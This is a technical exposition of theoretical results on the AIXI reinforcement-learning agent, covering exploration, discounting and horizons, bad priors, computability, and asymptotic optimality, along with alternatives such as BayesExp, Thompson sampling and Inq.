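AIXI may also abandon an action too early. Suppose a given AIXI starts with a and, if it receives only zeros, first leaves a at step s. The class contains an environment in which a gives reward 0 before step s and 1 from step s on, while an agent that has taken any other action receives 0 forever. This environment is computable because s is a fixed number. In it, AIXI leaves a at the step when a would have started to give reward 1, and forfeits a value of 1. An AIXI with another prior might wait longer, but it would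 fail in some other environment of the same kind.

AIXI may return to action a after each departure. If a gives no reward whenever AIXI returns to it, the claim implies that AIXI will leave again, and so will leave infinitely often. The proof does not limit the time between departures. An agent that tried another action only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the claim while taking a at almost every step.

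### When every action pays nothing

Now suppose that every action brings a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever. When AIXI stops repeating one action, it can only switch to another that also earns 0, and it cannot repeat that one forever either. By the same argument, AIXI cannot follow any other computable pattern of actions forever.

Let σ be a computable rule that names an action for each step, such as "alternate between a and b" or "press b at the prime-numbered steps and a at the others". Suppose AIXI followed σ from step T on. Consider an environment that gives reward 0 until the agent first deviates from σ after step T, and reward 1 forever from that deviation on. This environment is computable because σ is, and it predicts all the zeros, so its weight never falls below its starting weight. Deviating would therefore always have an expected value of at least that starting weight.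 But the expected value of AIXI's policy tends to 0, because the true environment gives no reward and is in the mixture, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

So AIXI's actions never settle into a computable pattern, and the sequence of actions is therefore incomputable. (If AIXI breaks ties at random, this holds with probability one, because there are only countably many computable rules.) Leike's theorem that no AIXI is computable follows, because a computable policy would produce a computable sequence of actions in this environment. His proof uses the same history. The environment he constructs rewards only an agent that departs from AIXI's policy, so AIXI would see only zeros there.

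The argument also applies to rules that restrict the agent without fixing its actions. Suppose the actions are a, b and c, and AIXI stopped using c after step T but switched incomputably between a and b. An environment that gives reward 1 forever after the next use of c has a positive weight that never falls below its starting value. The expected value of AIXI's policy still tends to zero, because the convergence theorem covers incomputable policies. AIXI must therefore take every action infinitely often.

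With geometric discounting, AIXI must also perform every finite string of actions infinitely often. Consider a string of k actions and an environment of starting weight w that gives reward 1 forever once the agent has performed the string after step T. If the agent starts the string at any later step, it receives the first reward at the k-th action, so the plan's expected value is at least w · γ^(k−1). For a string of 100 actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.37 w. If the string never occurred again, AIXI's vanishing expected value would eventually fall below this fixed value, which is impossible because AIXI maximises expected value.

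In a world without rewards, AIXI therefore tries every finite combination of buttons again and again. This resembles random exploration, but the prior fixes the whole sequence of presses in advance, apart from ties, and AIXI tries each combination because it might produce a reward. The results do not imply that AIXI takes all actions equally often. The exploration also depends on AIXI having no reward to lose. If one of the buttons gave a small reward, a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI pressing it and end the exploration.

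### Observations that no program generates

The claim assumes that the percepts under action a follow a computable measure. The rewards satisfy this assumption because they are all 0, but the observations might come from an uncomputable source. The published theorems do not treat this case directly, and the conclusions below are inferences from them.

The lower bound still holds. C copies ξ, so its weight stays at w_C whatever the agent observes, and the value of leaving a is always at least w_C. But the step showing that AIXI's expected value tends to zero may fail, because ξ may not dominate an incomputable measure, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires dominance.

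If the effective horizon stays bounded, the claim extends to a mild kind of incomputability, for which convergence on average is enough. Suppose that each press of a shows the result of a coin toss whose bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule of succession is computable, and it gives any n tosses at least 1/(n+1) times their true probability. While the agent takes a, the total log loss of ξ therefore exceeds that of the true measure by at most a constant plus ln(n+1). Divided by n, this excess tends to zero, so the errors in forecasts over any fixed number of steps tend to zero on average. With a bounded effective horizon, so do the errors in AIXI's estimate of its own value. But if AIXI repeated a forever without reward, its estimate would be at least w_C at every step while the true value tended to zero, so the average error could not tend to zero.

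Suppose next that the observations form an arbitrary infinite sequence, not one drawn from a probability measure. The rewards are then the predictable part of an otherwise unpredictable sequence, as in the work on selected bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove their bounds through a game in which one player places weights on finite strings, with a total of at most 1. Let the weight of each string of observations be the probability under ξ that the agent, taking action a at every step, sees exactly these observations with zero rewards and then receives a positive reward. These events exclude one another, so the weights add up to at most 1, as the game requires. Dividing the weight of the observations so far by the probability under ξ of those observations with zero rewards gives the probability of a positive reward at the next step. The other player's winning strategy implies that the squares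 of these probabilities have a finite sum along every sequence of observations, so the probabilities tend to zero.

An agent that counts only the next reward cannot take action a forever without reward. Its expected reward from a tends to zero on any sequence of observations, while another action always has an expected reward of at least w_C.

An agent that looks further ahead might behave differently. With a bounded effective horizon, a similar argument shows that the value of the plan "take *a* forever" also tends to zero, so AIXI stops intending to follow that plan. But it could still intend to take *a* once more and switch after the next observation, unless that observation made waiting look better. An incomputable source could happen to supply such an observation at every step, and AIXI would then keep taking *a* while always expecting to switch soon. When the observations follow a computable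 measure, merging rules this out, because AIXI learns to predict its own future actions along with its percepts. For arbitrary observations, accurate reward predictions do not rule it out, because AIXI's policy is incomputable and its departures from *a* are not a computable pattern in the sequence. It appears to be an open question whether some universal prior and some sequence of observations would produce this endless postponement.

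## How the length of the horizon changes the results

An agent that knows its environment perfectly can still postpone a reward forever if the way it weighs future rewards changes over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example in which an agent can move right or up at each step. Moving right gives no reward. The first move up gives a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and in general t/(t+1) at step t.

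Suppose the agent has a moving horizon of two steps, so it counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1 it can have a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves right and intends to move up afterwards. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it moves right again. It does the same at every later step and never receives a reward.

For an agent that discounts geometrically with factor 0.9, moving up at step t is worth 0.9^t · t/(t+1), which is highest at step 3. At step 3, the agent still ranks the remaining options as it did at step 1, so it moves up and receives 3/4.

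### Which agents keep to their plans

Let d^k_t be the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. Its discounting is time consistent if, in every environment, the agent at a later step still agrees with its earlier plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k with

d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no comparison between plans. It is also necessary. A reward at step t₁ and another at step t₂ can be chosen so that the agent is indifferent between them at step 1. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by step k, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a slight adjustment of the rewards makes it prefer one at step 1 and the other at step k.

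A fixed lifetime passes this test, as does any fixed list of weights γ_t, including the weights in AIXI's definition, but a moving horizon of two or more steps fails. If the weight depends only on the delay t − k, only geometric discounting passes, because the ratio between the weights at successive delays must be constant. Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

Hyperbolic discounting, which some economists use to describe how people choose, multiplies the value of a reward n days away by 1/(1 + κn). With κ = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, so a person plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 55, so the person takes the $100 instead.

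Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues produced this behaviour in a simulation, described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017). Their agent knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or forgo these rewards for six steps in a row and receive 1,000. Over 200 steps, always waiting for the larger reward earned 33,000, and always taking the 4 earned 792. At one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then wait for six steps, so it never waited and its total was 792. With geometric discounting, Lamont and colleagues found no case of the agent breaking its plans, though at a factor of 0.5 it wavered between the two policies, probably because sampling could not distinguish their nearly equal values.

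*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. An agent that knows how its weights will change can do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as players in a game and show that a rational policy exists. In the two-step horizon example, one such policy moves up only at even-numbered steps. At step 1 the agent waits, because it correctly expects to move up at step 2. At step 2 it moves up and takes the 2/3, because it knows that it would not move up at step 3, so waiting would gain it nothing within its horizon.

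Small departures from consistency cause only a limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, as judged at step 1, is at most the total change in the weights from step to step plus a small remainder. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cannot cause a failure like the endless postponement.

### Removing the horizon

Consistency does not determine how long the horizon should be. A fixed lifetime m is the right choice if the designer knows it, but Hutter points out that people usually decide how long to run an agent based on how well it is doing. Geometric discounting needs no lifetime, but it introduces a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

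Taking whatever action is best for arbitrarily large m avoids the choice of m, but it can leave the agent with no reward. In Hutter's example, an agent may take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday begins, and in the limit the agent works forever and receives a total reward of 0. Better learning would not help, because the agent already knows the rule.

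Maximising the long-run average reward fails for a different reason. Changing finitely many rewards does not change this average, so an agent could behave arbitrarily badly for its first million steps and still count as optimal.

In 2003, Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon mattered much, provided it was very long and simple to describe. Later results on bad priors suggest that it does, because a threat of future punishment affects only an agent that looks far enough ahead.

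### Predicting a sequence for reward

Sequence prediction can be posed as a task in which an agent guesses the next bit and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent needs no separate observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. If the agent knows the source of the sequence, its horizon makes no difference. Its guesses do not affect later bits, so the best policy is always to guess the more likely next bit.

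AIXI's mixture, however, also contains environments in which a guess does affect later rewards. With a horizon of 1 these effects carry no weight, and AIXI makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence. Let μ be the true environment and w_μ its starting weight. Since μ predicts every reward with certainty, its weight after a history h is w_μ/ξ(h), so the correct guess has at least this probability of reward under ξ. If AIXI guesses wrongly, it must have given its own guess at least as high a probability of reward. The reward does not come, and ξ(h) falls by at least w_μ. As ξ(h) starts at 1 at most and never falls below w_μ, the number of mistakes is at most

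1/w_μ − 1.

For a weight of 2^(−10), AIXI makes at most 1,023 mistakes, whereas a passive predictor that guesses the likelier bit makes at most 10. Each of the passive predictor's mistakes rules out at least half of the current weight. AIXI's mixture may assign a low expected reward to both guesses, in which case a mistake rules out very little. Hutter derived a bound of the order of 2^K(μ). He suspected, but did not prove, that a bound proportional to K(μ) also holds, because he could not construct a sequence that caused more mistakes than that.

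A longer horizon can remove even the weak guarantee. Suppose every bit in the sequence is 1, and let π be the policy that guesses 0, 0, 1 over and over. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever after any other guess, so it keeps following π and gets one bit in three right. Leike and Hutter note that guessing at random would do better.

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following π even when the horizon is short. With geometric discounting at a factor of 0.1, nine-tenths of the weight is on the next reward, but π still has a value of 0.1² · 0.9/(1 − 0.1³), or about 0.009, just before its two wrong guesses. The prior therefore only needs a small enough threshold. An agent that counts only the next reward, however, ignores punishment at later steps, so it guesses the other bit when it expects π's next guess to be wrong.

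Short-sightedness works here because each reward depends only on the latest guess. It is a poor remedy in general, as the earlier chess example showed.

### A prior that makes every action equally good

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, a bad prior can remove all preference between actions. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior does this with the random mask described in the previous section. If there are two actions, the resulting mixture is

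ξ′(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = 2^(−m) · Σ_s ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ s),

where s runs over all 2^m strings of m actions. The right-hand side does not contain the agent's actions. With m = 1, suppose that ξ gives the right button a probability of 0.9 of paying 1 and the left button none. Under ξ′ both buttons pay with probability 0.45, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. For more than two actions, one numbers them in a circle and lets the mask shift each action by a random amount.

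With a lifetime of m steps, AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The machine behind the indifference prior is easier to recognise as unnatural than the one behind the dogmatic prior. Every program for it must begin with the mask, so none has m bits or fewer. Making it imitate the ordinary machine therefore takes m bits, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps, compared with 7 bits for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. A rule that admits only machines with short compilers in both directions would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes.

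The indifference prior also has to be chosen for a particular lifetime, m. If the designer extends the lifetime beyond m without changing the machine, the actions after step m matter again, and the theorem no longer holds. Leike and Hutter compare this with Solomonoff induction on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits. The usual bound then allows m mistakes, so it guarantees nothing about the first m symbols.

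The first m actions stay irrelevant even if the agent lives forever, because averaging over the mask removes their influence on all later percepts. Under this prior, an AIXI with an infinite lifetime and unlucky tie-breaking could therefore press a dead button for its first m actions. It must eventually press something else, but since m can be any number, no single limit on the waiting time holds for every universal prior.

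### How long AIXI can repeat a lowest-reward action

For a given prior, one can calculate a limit. Suppose action *a* always brings a blank observation and a reward of 0, and let w_μ be the starting weight of the true environment. Let δ be a positive number such that, after some step T, taking another action always has a value of at least δ under ξ. The proof in the previous section shows that δ can be the starting weight of an environment that predicts everything seen so far and gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first departure from *a* onward.

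Take an agent with a horizon of 1. Whenever it chooses *a* after step T, its expected reward from *a* must be at least δ, so ξ gives a positive reward a probability of at least δ. The reward is 0 instead, which multiplies ξ(h) by at most 1 − δ. After N such steps, ξ(h) is at most (1 − δ)^N. But μ predicted all of these percepts, so ξ(h) is still at least w_μ. Hence

N ≤ ln(1/w_μ)/δ.

With w_μ = 2^(−10) and δ = 2^(−20), the agent repeats *a* at most about 7.3 million more times. Halving the weight w_μ raises this limit by (ln 2)/δ, or about 727,000 steps, while halving the weight δ doubles the limit.

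A slightly tighter limit holds when δ is the prior weight of an environment that predicted every percept with certainty. That environment's posterior weight grows to δ/ξ(h) as other hypotheses fail, so each zero lowers ξ(h) by at least δ. The limit is then 1/δ, or about 1.05 million steps.

If the observations under *a* are random and only the reward is fixed at 0, the limit holds with high probability. The ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) is always at least w_μ, but each further reward of 0 multiplies its expected value by at most 1 − δ. If an agent takes *a* from the first step, the probability that it repeats *a* N times is therefore at most (1 − δ)^N/w_μ. With the same numbers, the agent leaves *a* within about 14.5 million steps with probability at least 99.9%.

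An agent with a longer horizon may choose *a* without expecting any reward at the next step, so single steps no longer suffice for the count. Instead, divide time into blocks of one effective horizon, with a tolerance of δ/2. At the start of a block, AIXI expects a value of at least δ. Rewards after the block can supply at most δ/2 of it, as Leike shows for any value cut off at the effective horizon. The rest must come from the block itself, so ξ gives a probability of at least δ/2 to some positive reward within the block. If AIXI takes *a* throughout and sees only zeros, ξ(h) shrinks to at most 1 − δ/2 of its previous size. The number of complete blocks is therefore at most

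2 · ln(1/w_μ)/δ,

which is about 14.5 million in the example. How many steps this makes depends on the length of a block.

| Discounting | Length of a block at tolerance 2^(−21) | Limit on repetitions of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 139 steps | about 2 billion |
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 1,449 steps | about 21 billion |
| Weights of 1/t² | about 2.1 million times the current step | a number with about 92 million digits |

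All blocks have the same length with geometric discounting, but with weights of 1/t² the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so each block multiplies the current step number by about 2.1 million. The total number of steps after 14.5 million such blocks is finite but too large to have any practical meaning.

All of these are upper limits, and AIXI may stay well below them. They allow for the worst case, in which the mixture's expected future reward for *a* is always just high enough to keep the agent waiting and falls as slowly as possible.

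### When leaving cannot be undone

The example with three hypotheses shows how far the formula's limit can exceed the actual number of presses. Under H, with weight 0.50, *a* gives a reward of 1 half of the time. Under Z, with weight 0.49, every press gives 0. Under G, with weight 0.01, *b* gives 1 at every press and *a* always gives 0. If Z is true, the formula for a horizon of 1 gives a limit of ln(1/0.49)/0.01, or about 71 presses, but the agent leaves *a* after five zeros.

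With a longer horizon, the result depends on whether the agent can go back to *a*. Write w_H and w_G for the current weights of H and G, and γ for the discount factor. Suppose first that under H a single press of *b* ends all further reward from *a*. If the agent leaves now, its value is w_G. If it presses *a* once more and leaves only after another zero, its value is

γ · w_G + ½ · (1 − γ/2) · w_H.

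The first term is the reward under G, one step late. The second covers the chance that *a* pays after all, in which case the agent stays with it. Leaving is better when

(1 − γ) · w_G > ½ · (1 − γ/2) · w_H.

As γ approaches 1, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero. A patient agent loses almost nothing by waiting one more step, but under H it would lose a lifetime of reward by leaving too early.

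If *b* does *a* no harm, as in the original example, the agent can test *b* once and return after a zero. Leaving now is then worth w_G + ½γ · w_H, and the same comparison gives

w_G > ½ · (1 − γ/2) · w_H.

A longer horizon now makes the agent leave slightly sooner, because the test costs one step and its result is useful forever.

| Discount factor | Zeros before leaving, if the agent can return to *a* | Zeros before leaving, if it cannot |
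|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next reward counts) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 14 |

Even in the irreversible case, the delay grows slowly with the horizon. Each zero halves the weight of H relative to G, so a horizon ten times as long adds only about three zeros. For a factor of 0.99 and blocks of 528 steps, the general limit is about 75,000 presses, while the agent needs 11. A universal mixture can have much longer delays than this example because it contains many hypotheses that predict reward from *a* at later and later times.

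### Where a long horizon helps

A long horizon makes exploration less harmful when the agent can recover from mistakes. In an ergodic Markov decision process, every state stays within reach, so a bad experiment leads to a period of low reward but doesn't ruin the agent's whole future. Suppose the period lasts 1,000 steps. With geometric discounting at 0.99, those steps carry 99.996% of the remaining weight, and the risk of such a loss may stop the agent from ever experimenting. With weights of 1/t², they carry only about 0.1% of the remaining weight for an agent at step one million, and the share keeps falling as t grows.

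This idea underlies an exception that Leike and Hutter make to their negative results, citing a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book. If an agent maximises value under a mixture of ergodic Markov decision processes and its effective horizon grows without bound, its value converges to the best attainable value in every environment of that class. If the effective horizon is bounded, a bad prior can prevent this convergence.

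The theorem requires every environment in the mixture to be ergodic, not just the true one. AIXI's mixture also contains environments in which one wrong action brings zero reward forever. This removes all remaining value whether the horizon is ten steps or ten billion, so a longer horizon doesn't weaken a dogmatic prior.

### What the horizon does to computability

If the environment is known and computable, an infinite horizon adds no fundamental difficulty to planning. The agent can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value by ignoring everything beyond its effective horizon and searching the finite tree of actions and percepts before that point.

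If AIXI has a fixed lifetime m, whether its policy is computable is an almost trivial question, because some program prints the finite table of everything AIXI does, even if nobody knows which program. *On the Computability of AIXI* therefore examines how hard it is to find the policy when m is part of the input, and compares this with an infinite lifetime with discounted rewards.

The answer depends on how the value treats sequences that end. The value used so far adds up rewards step by step, so a reward received before an ending counts. Hutter's older, iterative definition adds up the rewards over m steps, weights each total by the probability that the percepts continue up to step m, and then lets m go to infinity. Rewards therefore count only if the agent survives forever. For example, repeating the risky action, which gave a reward of 1 but ended the interaction with probability 1/2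 each time, has a value of 1/3 under the step-by-step definition. Its value is 0 under the iterative definition, because the probability of surviving forever is zero.

Endless survival also makes computation harder. One can confirm that a program prints a next symbol by running it until the symbol appears, but confirming that it prints symbols forever would require doing this infinitely many times. The table shows the consequences. "In the limit" means that an algorithm can make guesses that eventually settle on an answer, without ever indicating that they have settled. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program stops.

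| Policy | Lifetime m as input | Endless life with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal in a known computable environment | computable | computable |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, step-by-step value | in the limit | in the limit |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, iterative value | in the limit | in the limit with a halting oracle, but not without one |
| Exactly optimal AIXI, step-by-step value | in the limit with a halting oracle | in the limit with a halting oracle |

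The proof of the negative entry in the third row is for a particular universal machine. With the step-by-step value, an infinite horizon is no harder on this scale than a finite one. Exact optimality is harder for both kinds of horizon, because the agent would have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, and estimates that only converge may never settle this.

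## Whether AIXI comes to act optimally in the long run

AIXI eventually leaves any action that gives only the lowest reward, but it may switch to another poor one. A stronger requirement is that its value converge to the best attainable value. Unlike the Legg-Hutter score, this requirement does not depend on a universal prior. It also excludes some policies, whereas every policy is Pareto optimal. AIXI does not meet even a weak version of this requirement, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) as the only criterion yet known for general environments that is neither trivial nor subjective.

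### Optimal from now on or from the start

The definitions come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let h_t be the history of the first t steps that a policy π produces in an environment μ. The policy's shortfall after this history is

Δ_t = V\*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t).

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if Δ_t tends to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero.

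For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, another does so with probability 1/3, and discounting is geometric with factor 0.9. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because just before each pull of the worse lever its value is at least 1/30 below the optimal value.

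Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current history. Regret compares it with the best policy from the start:

R_m(π, μ) = (the highest expected total reward of any policy over m steps) − (the expected total reward of π over m steps).

The rewards in this formula are not discounted. Researchers usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that R_m/m tends to zero.

Two environments with two buttons show how these standards differ. In the first, pressing left at step 1 brings a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing right brings 0 at every step. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Later presses have no effect, so even after a wrong choice, the agent does as well as the best policy could from that point. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. But a wrong choice loses m units of reward over m steps. If the agent presses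 left at step 1 with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)m in the first environment and pm in the second, so it is at least m/2 in one of them.

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it has entered a state of permanent zero reward. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes cannot be undone.

### How AIXI stops exploring

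Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and his result covers any prior fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

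*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example of an agent that stops exploring. One button always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never paying, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

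Testing the second button is worthwhile at step 0. The test succeeds with probability 1/4, and if it fails, the agent can return to the safe button. This plan is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing.

Now suppose a test at step 100 has failed. The probability that the second button never pays has risen to 102/103. Another test costs one reward of 1/2 if the button never pays, so a plan that begins with a test is worth at most

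(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

The agent therefore never tests again. The same calculation rules out a further test after any failure from step 9 on, so the agent makes at most ten tests. Suppose the last test is at step s and the button starts giving reward 1 at step s + 1. The agent then gets 1/2 per step forever when it could get 1. Its average shortfall tends to 1/2, so it isn't even weakly optimal.

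A similar argument works for the full universal mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)) and geometric discounting. Let μ be an environment in which the left button always pays a small reward r and the right button always pays 0, and let w be its starting weight. The weight of μ never falls below w, because μ predicts every percept with certainty. Pressing left forever is therefore always worth at least w · r under the mixture, and AIXI's policy is worth at least as much.

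Let k be large enough that γ^k is less than w. Whenever AIXI begins a run of k right presses, the true value of its policy is at most γ^k · r, which is below w · r by a fixed margin. But AIXI's estimate of its policy's value converges to the true value, so it can begin such runs only finitely often. Let T be a step after which it begins none.

Next, suppose we change μ so that k right presses in a row after step T make every later reward 1. The new environment is computable. AIXI never completes the run, so it sees the same percepts as in μ and receives at most r at each step, while the best policy always has a value of at least γ^k. We can choose r so that γ^k is larger than r. With r = 2^(−n), describing μ takes little more than describing n, so for large n the weight w is far larger than r. If r is 2^(−50), w is 2^(−20) and γ is 0.99, then k is 1,380 and γ^k is about a billion times r.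 AIXI's shortfall then stays near one millionth forever, but the definition requires it to vanish on average. A dogmatic prior can make the shortfall much larger.

These results are consistent with AIXI leaving a lowest-reward action. In both examples, AIXI stops exploring because exploring would mean giving up a positive reward. If r were 0, the fixed margin between w · r and γ^k · r would disappear, so the proof would fail. In the example with tests, if the safe button gave a reward of 0, the agent would lose nothing by testing and would have no reason to stop.

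### What the discounting allows

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount weights, no policy that is a fixed function of the history is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, so part of the difficulty affects every agent.

Their proof again uses two buttons. In an environment μ, left always gives a reward of 1/2 and right always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must have a value close to 1/2 at every late step, so after some step T it can no longer press right throughout a block of steps that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight. (With a discount factor of 0.99, such a block has 29 steps.) A second environment matches μ until the agent presses right throughout such a block after step T, and from then on right gives a reward of 1. The policy never triggers this change, so its value there is at most 1/2. The best policy presses right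 throughout the block and then receives 1 at every step, for a value of about 3/4.

The weak standard allows exploration as long as the fraction of time the agent spends on it tends to zero. Whether that is enough exploration depends on the horizon. With discount weights of 1/(t(t+1)), half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, so an agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t to discover something worthwhile.

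Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no weakly optimal policy exists for these weights. Suppose left pays 1/2 and right pays 1/4. If the agent pressed right from step t to step 2t for infinitely many t, its value would be too low by at least 1/16 for about a quarter of the steps up to each 2t, so its average shortfall would reach at least 1/64 infinitely often. A weakly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop making such runs. It would then also miss the reward in an environment where one more such run would make right pay 1 from then on. There, the best policy is worth at least 5/8, and the agent gets at most 1/2.

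With geometric discounting, the horizon has a fixed length, and a weakly optimal policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter's policy goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step t, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. In the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts, which total roughly 100 exploratory steps.

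The bursts are too rare to affect the average, but they happen often enough to expose a bad model. If the policy's chosen environment led to poor actions on a fixed fraction of steps, infinitely many bursts would begin at such steps. Late bursts are longer than the effective horizon, and in each one the random actions have some fixed positive probability of matching the best policy for the true environment throughout the horizon, so eventually they do match it. The result contradicts the chosen environment, and the policy moves on to the next one on its list.

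No deterministic computable policy is weakly optimal, because for each one there is an environment that gives reward 1 exactly when the agent departs from that policy. However, Leike constructed a weakly optimal agent that an algorithm can approximate in the limit.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration to AIXI. Its algorithm repeats the following steps:

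1. Compute how much the agent would expect to learn about the environment if it sought only information for one effective horizon.
2. If this amount exceeds a threshold ε_t, follow the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take the action that AIXI would take.

If its prior has finite entropy, BayesExp has only a finite amount to learn. The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, so it needs weights that fall slightly faster. With 100 bits of initial uncertainty and a threshold of 0.1 bits, for example, it makes at most 1,000 bursts of exploration, on average over the prior. Later bursts happen only because the threshold falls towards zero over time, and they become rarer. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues report in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that BayesExp is weakly optimal whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's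 age.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments or levers, explores without computing information gain. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. AIXI instead follows the policy that does best on a weighted average over all the environments.

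In the earlier button example, AIXI keeps pressing the left button, which gives a reward of 0.02, because the right button gives 1 only in environment A, which has a prior weight of 1/100, and ends all reward in environment B. A Thompson sampler draws A once in every hundred draws on average, and then presses right. BayesExp presses right once its threshold drops below 0.08 bits, the amount it expects to learn from the press. Both agents are asymptotically optimal here whichever environment is true, because in B no action earns any reward after the press. But their average reward over the two environments, weighted by the prior, ends up at 0.01, compared with 0.02 for AIXI.

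A dogmatic prior cannot trap a Thompson sampler permanently. Even if 99% of the weight stays on a false threat, the agent still draws another hypothesis 1% of the time and acts on it. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, for any discount weights.

The theorem even covers the weights 1/(t(t+1)), for which no policy is weakly optimal. The two results are compatible because the expected shortfall at each step can tend to zero even though the average shortfall over the agent's life does not converge. Suppose an agent decides at each step 2^k, with probability 1/k, to explore until step 2^(k+1). The chance that it is exploring at step t tends to zero as t grows, and so does its expected shortfall. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent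 explores infinitely often, and each time its average shortfall rises by a fixed amount.

### When low regret follows

Asymptotic optimality leads to low regret only if the agent can recover from its early mistakes. Leike and colleagues formulate this as a condition on the environment. Let one agent follow the optimal policy from the start, and let another follow any policy π for the first t − 1 steps. The environment μ is recoverable if the two agents then have nearly the same prospects:

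sup_π | E^(π\*)_μ[V\*_μ(h_(t−1))] − E^π_μ[V\*_μ(h_(t−1))] | → 0 as t grows,

where π\* is the optimal policy in μ. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, given some further conditions on the discount weights. Thompson sampling is one such policy.

The pair of environments where the first press decides everything fails this condition, because one agent has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. When mistakes are temporary, whether an environment meets the condition depends on the discounting. Suppose a machine normally gives a reward of 1 at every step, but a wrong press stops the rewards for 1,000 steps. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, those 1,000 steps have nearly all the remaining weight however late the wrong press comes, so the machine is not recoverable in this sense. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, they have about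 39% of the remaining weight at step one million and 0.5% at step ten billion. The difference in value tends to zero, so the machine is recoverable.

Geometric discounting satisfies the theorem's other conditions, but Leike and colleagues point out that it makes the recoverability condition very demanding, because the environment must allow faster recovery as time goes on. Without recoverability, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward can have linear regret, since it may give up a large amount of later reward for a small immediate gain.

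### A strongly optimal agent after all

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented an agent called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). They proved that Inq's value converges to the optimal value with probability one in every computable stochastic environment, provided its horizon is bounded. This class includes the deterministic environments in which Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no policy is strongly optimal.

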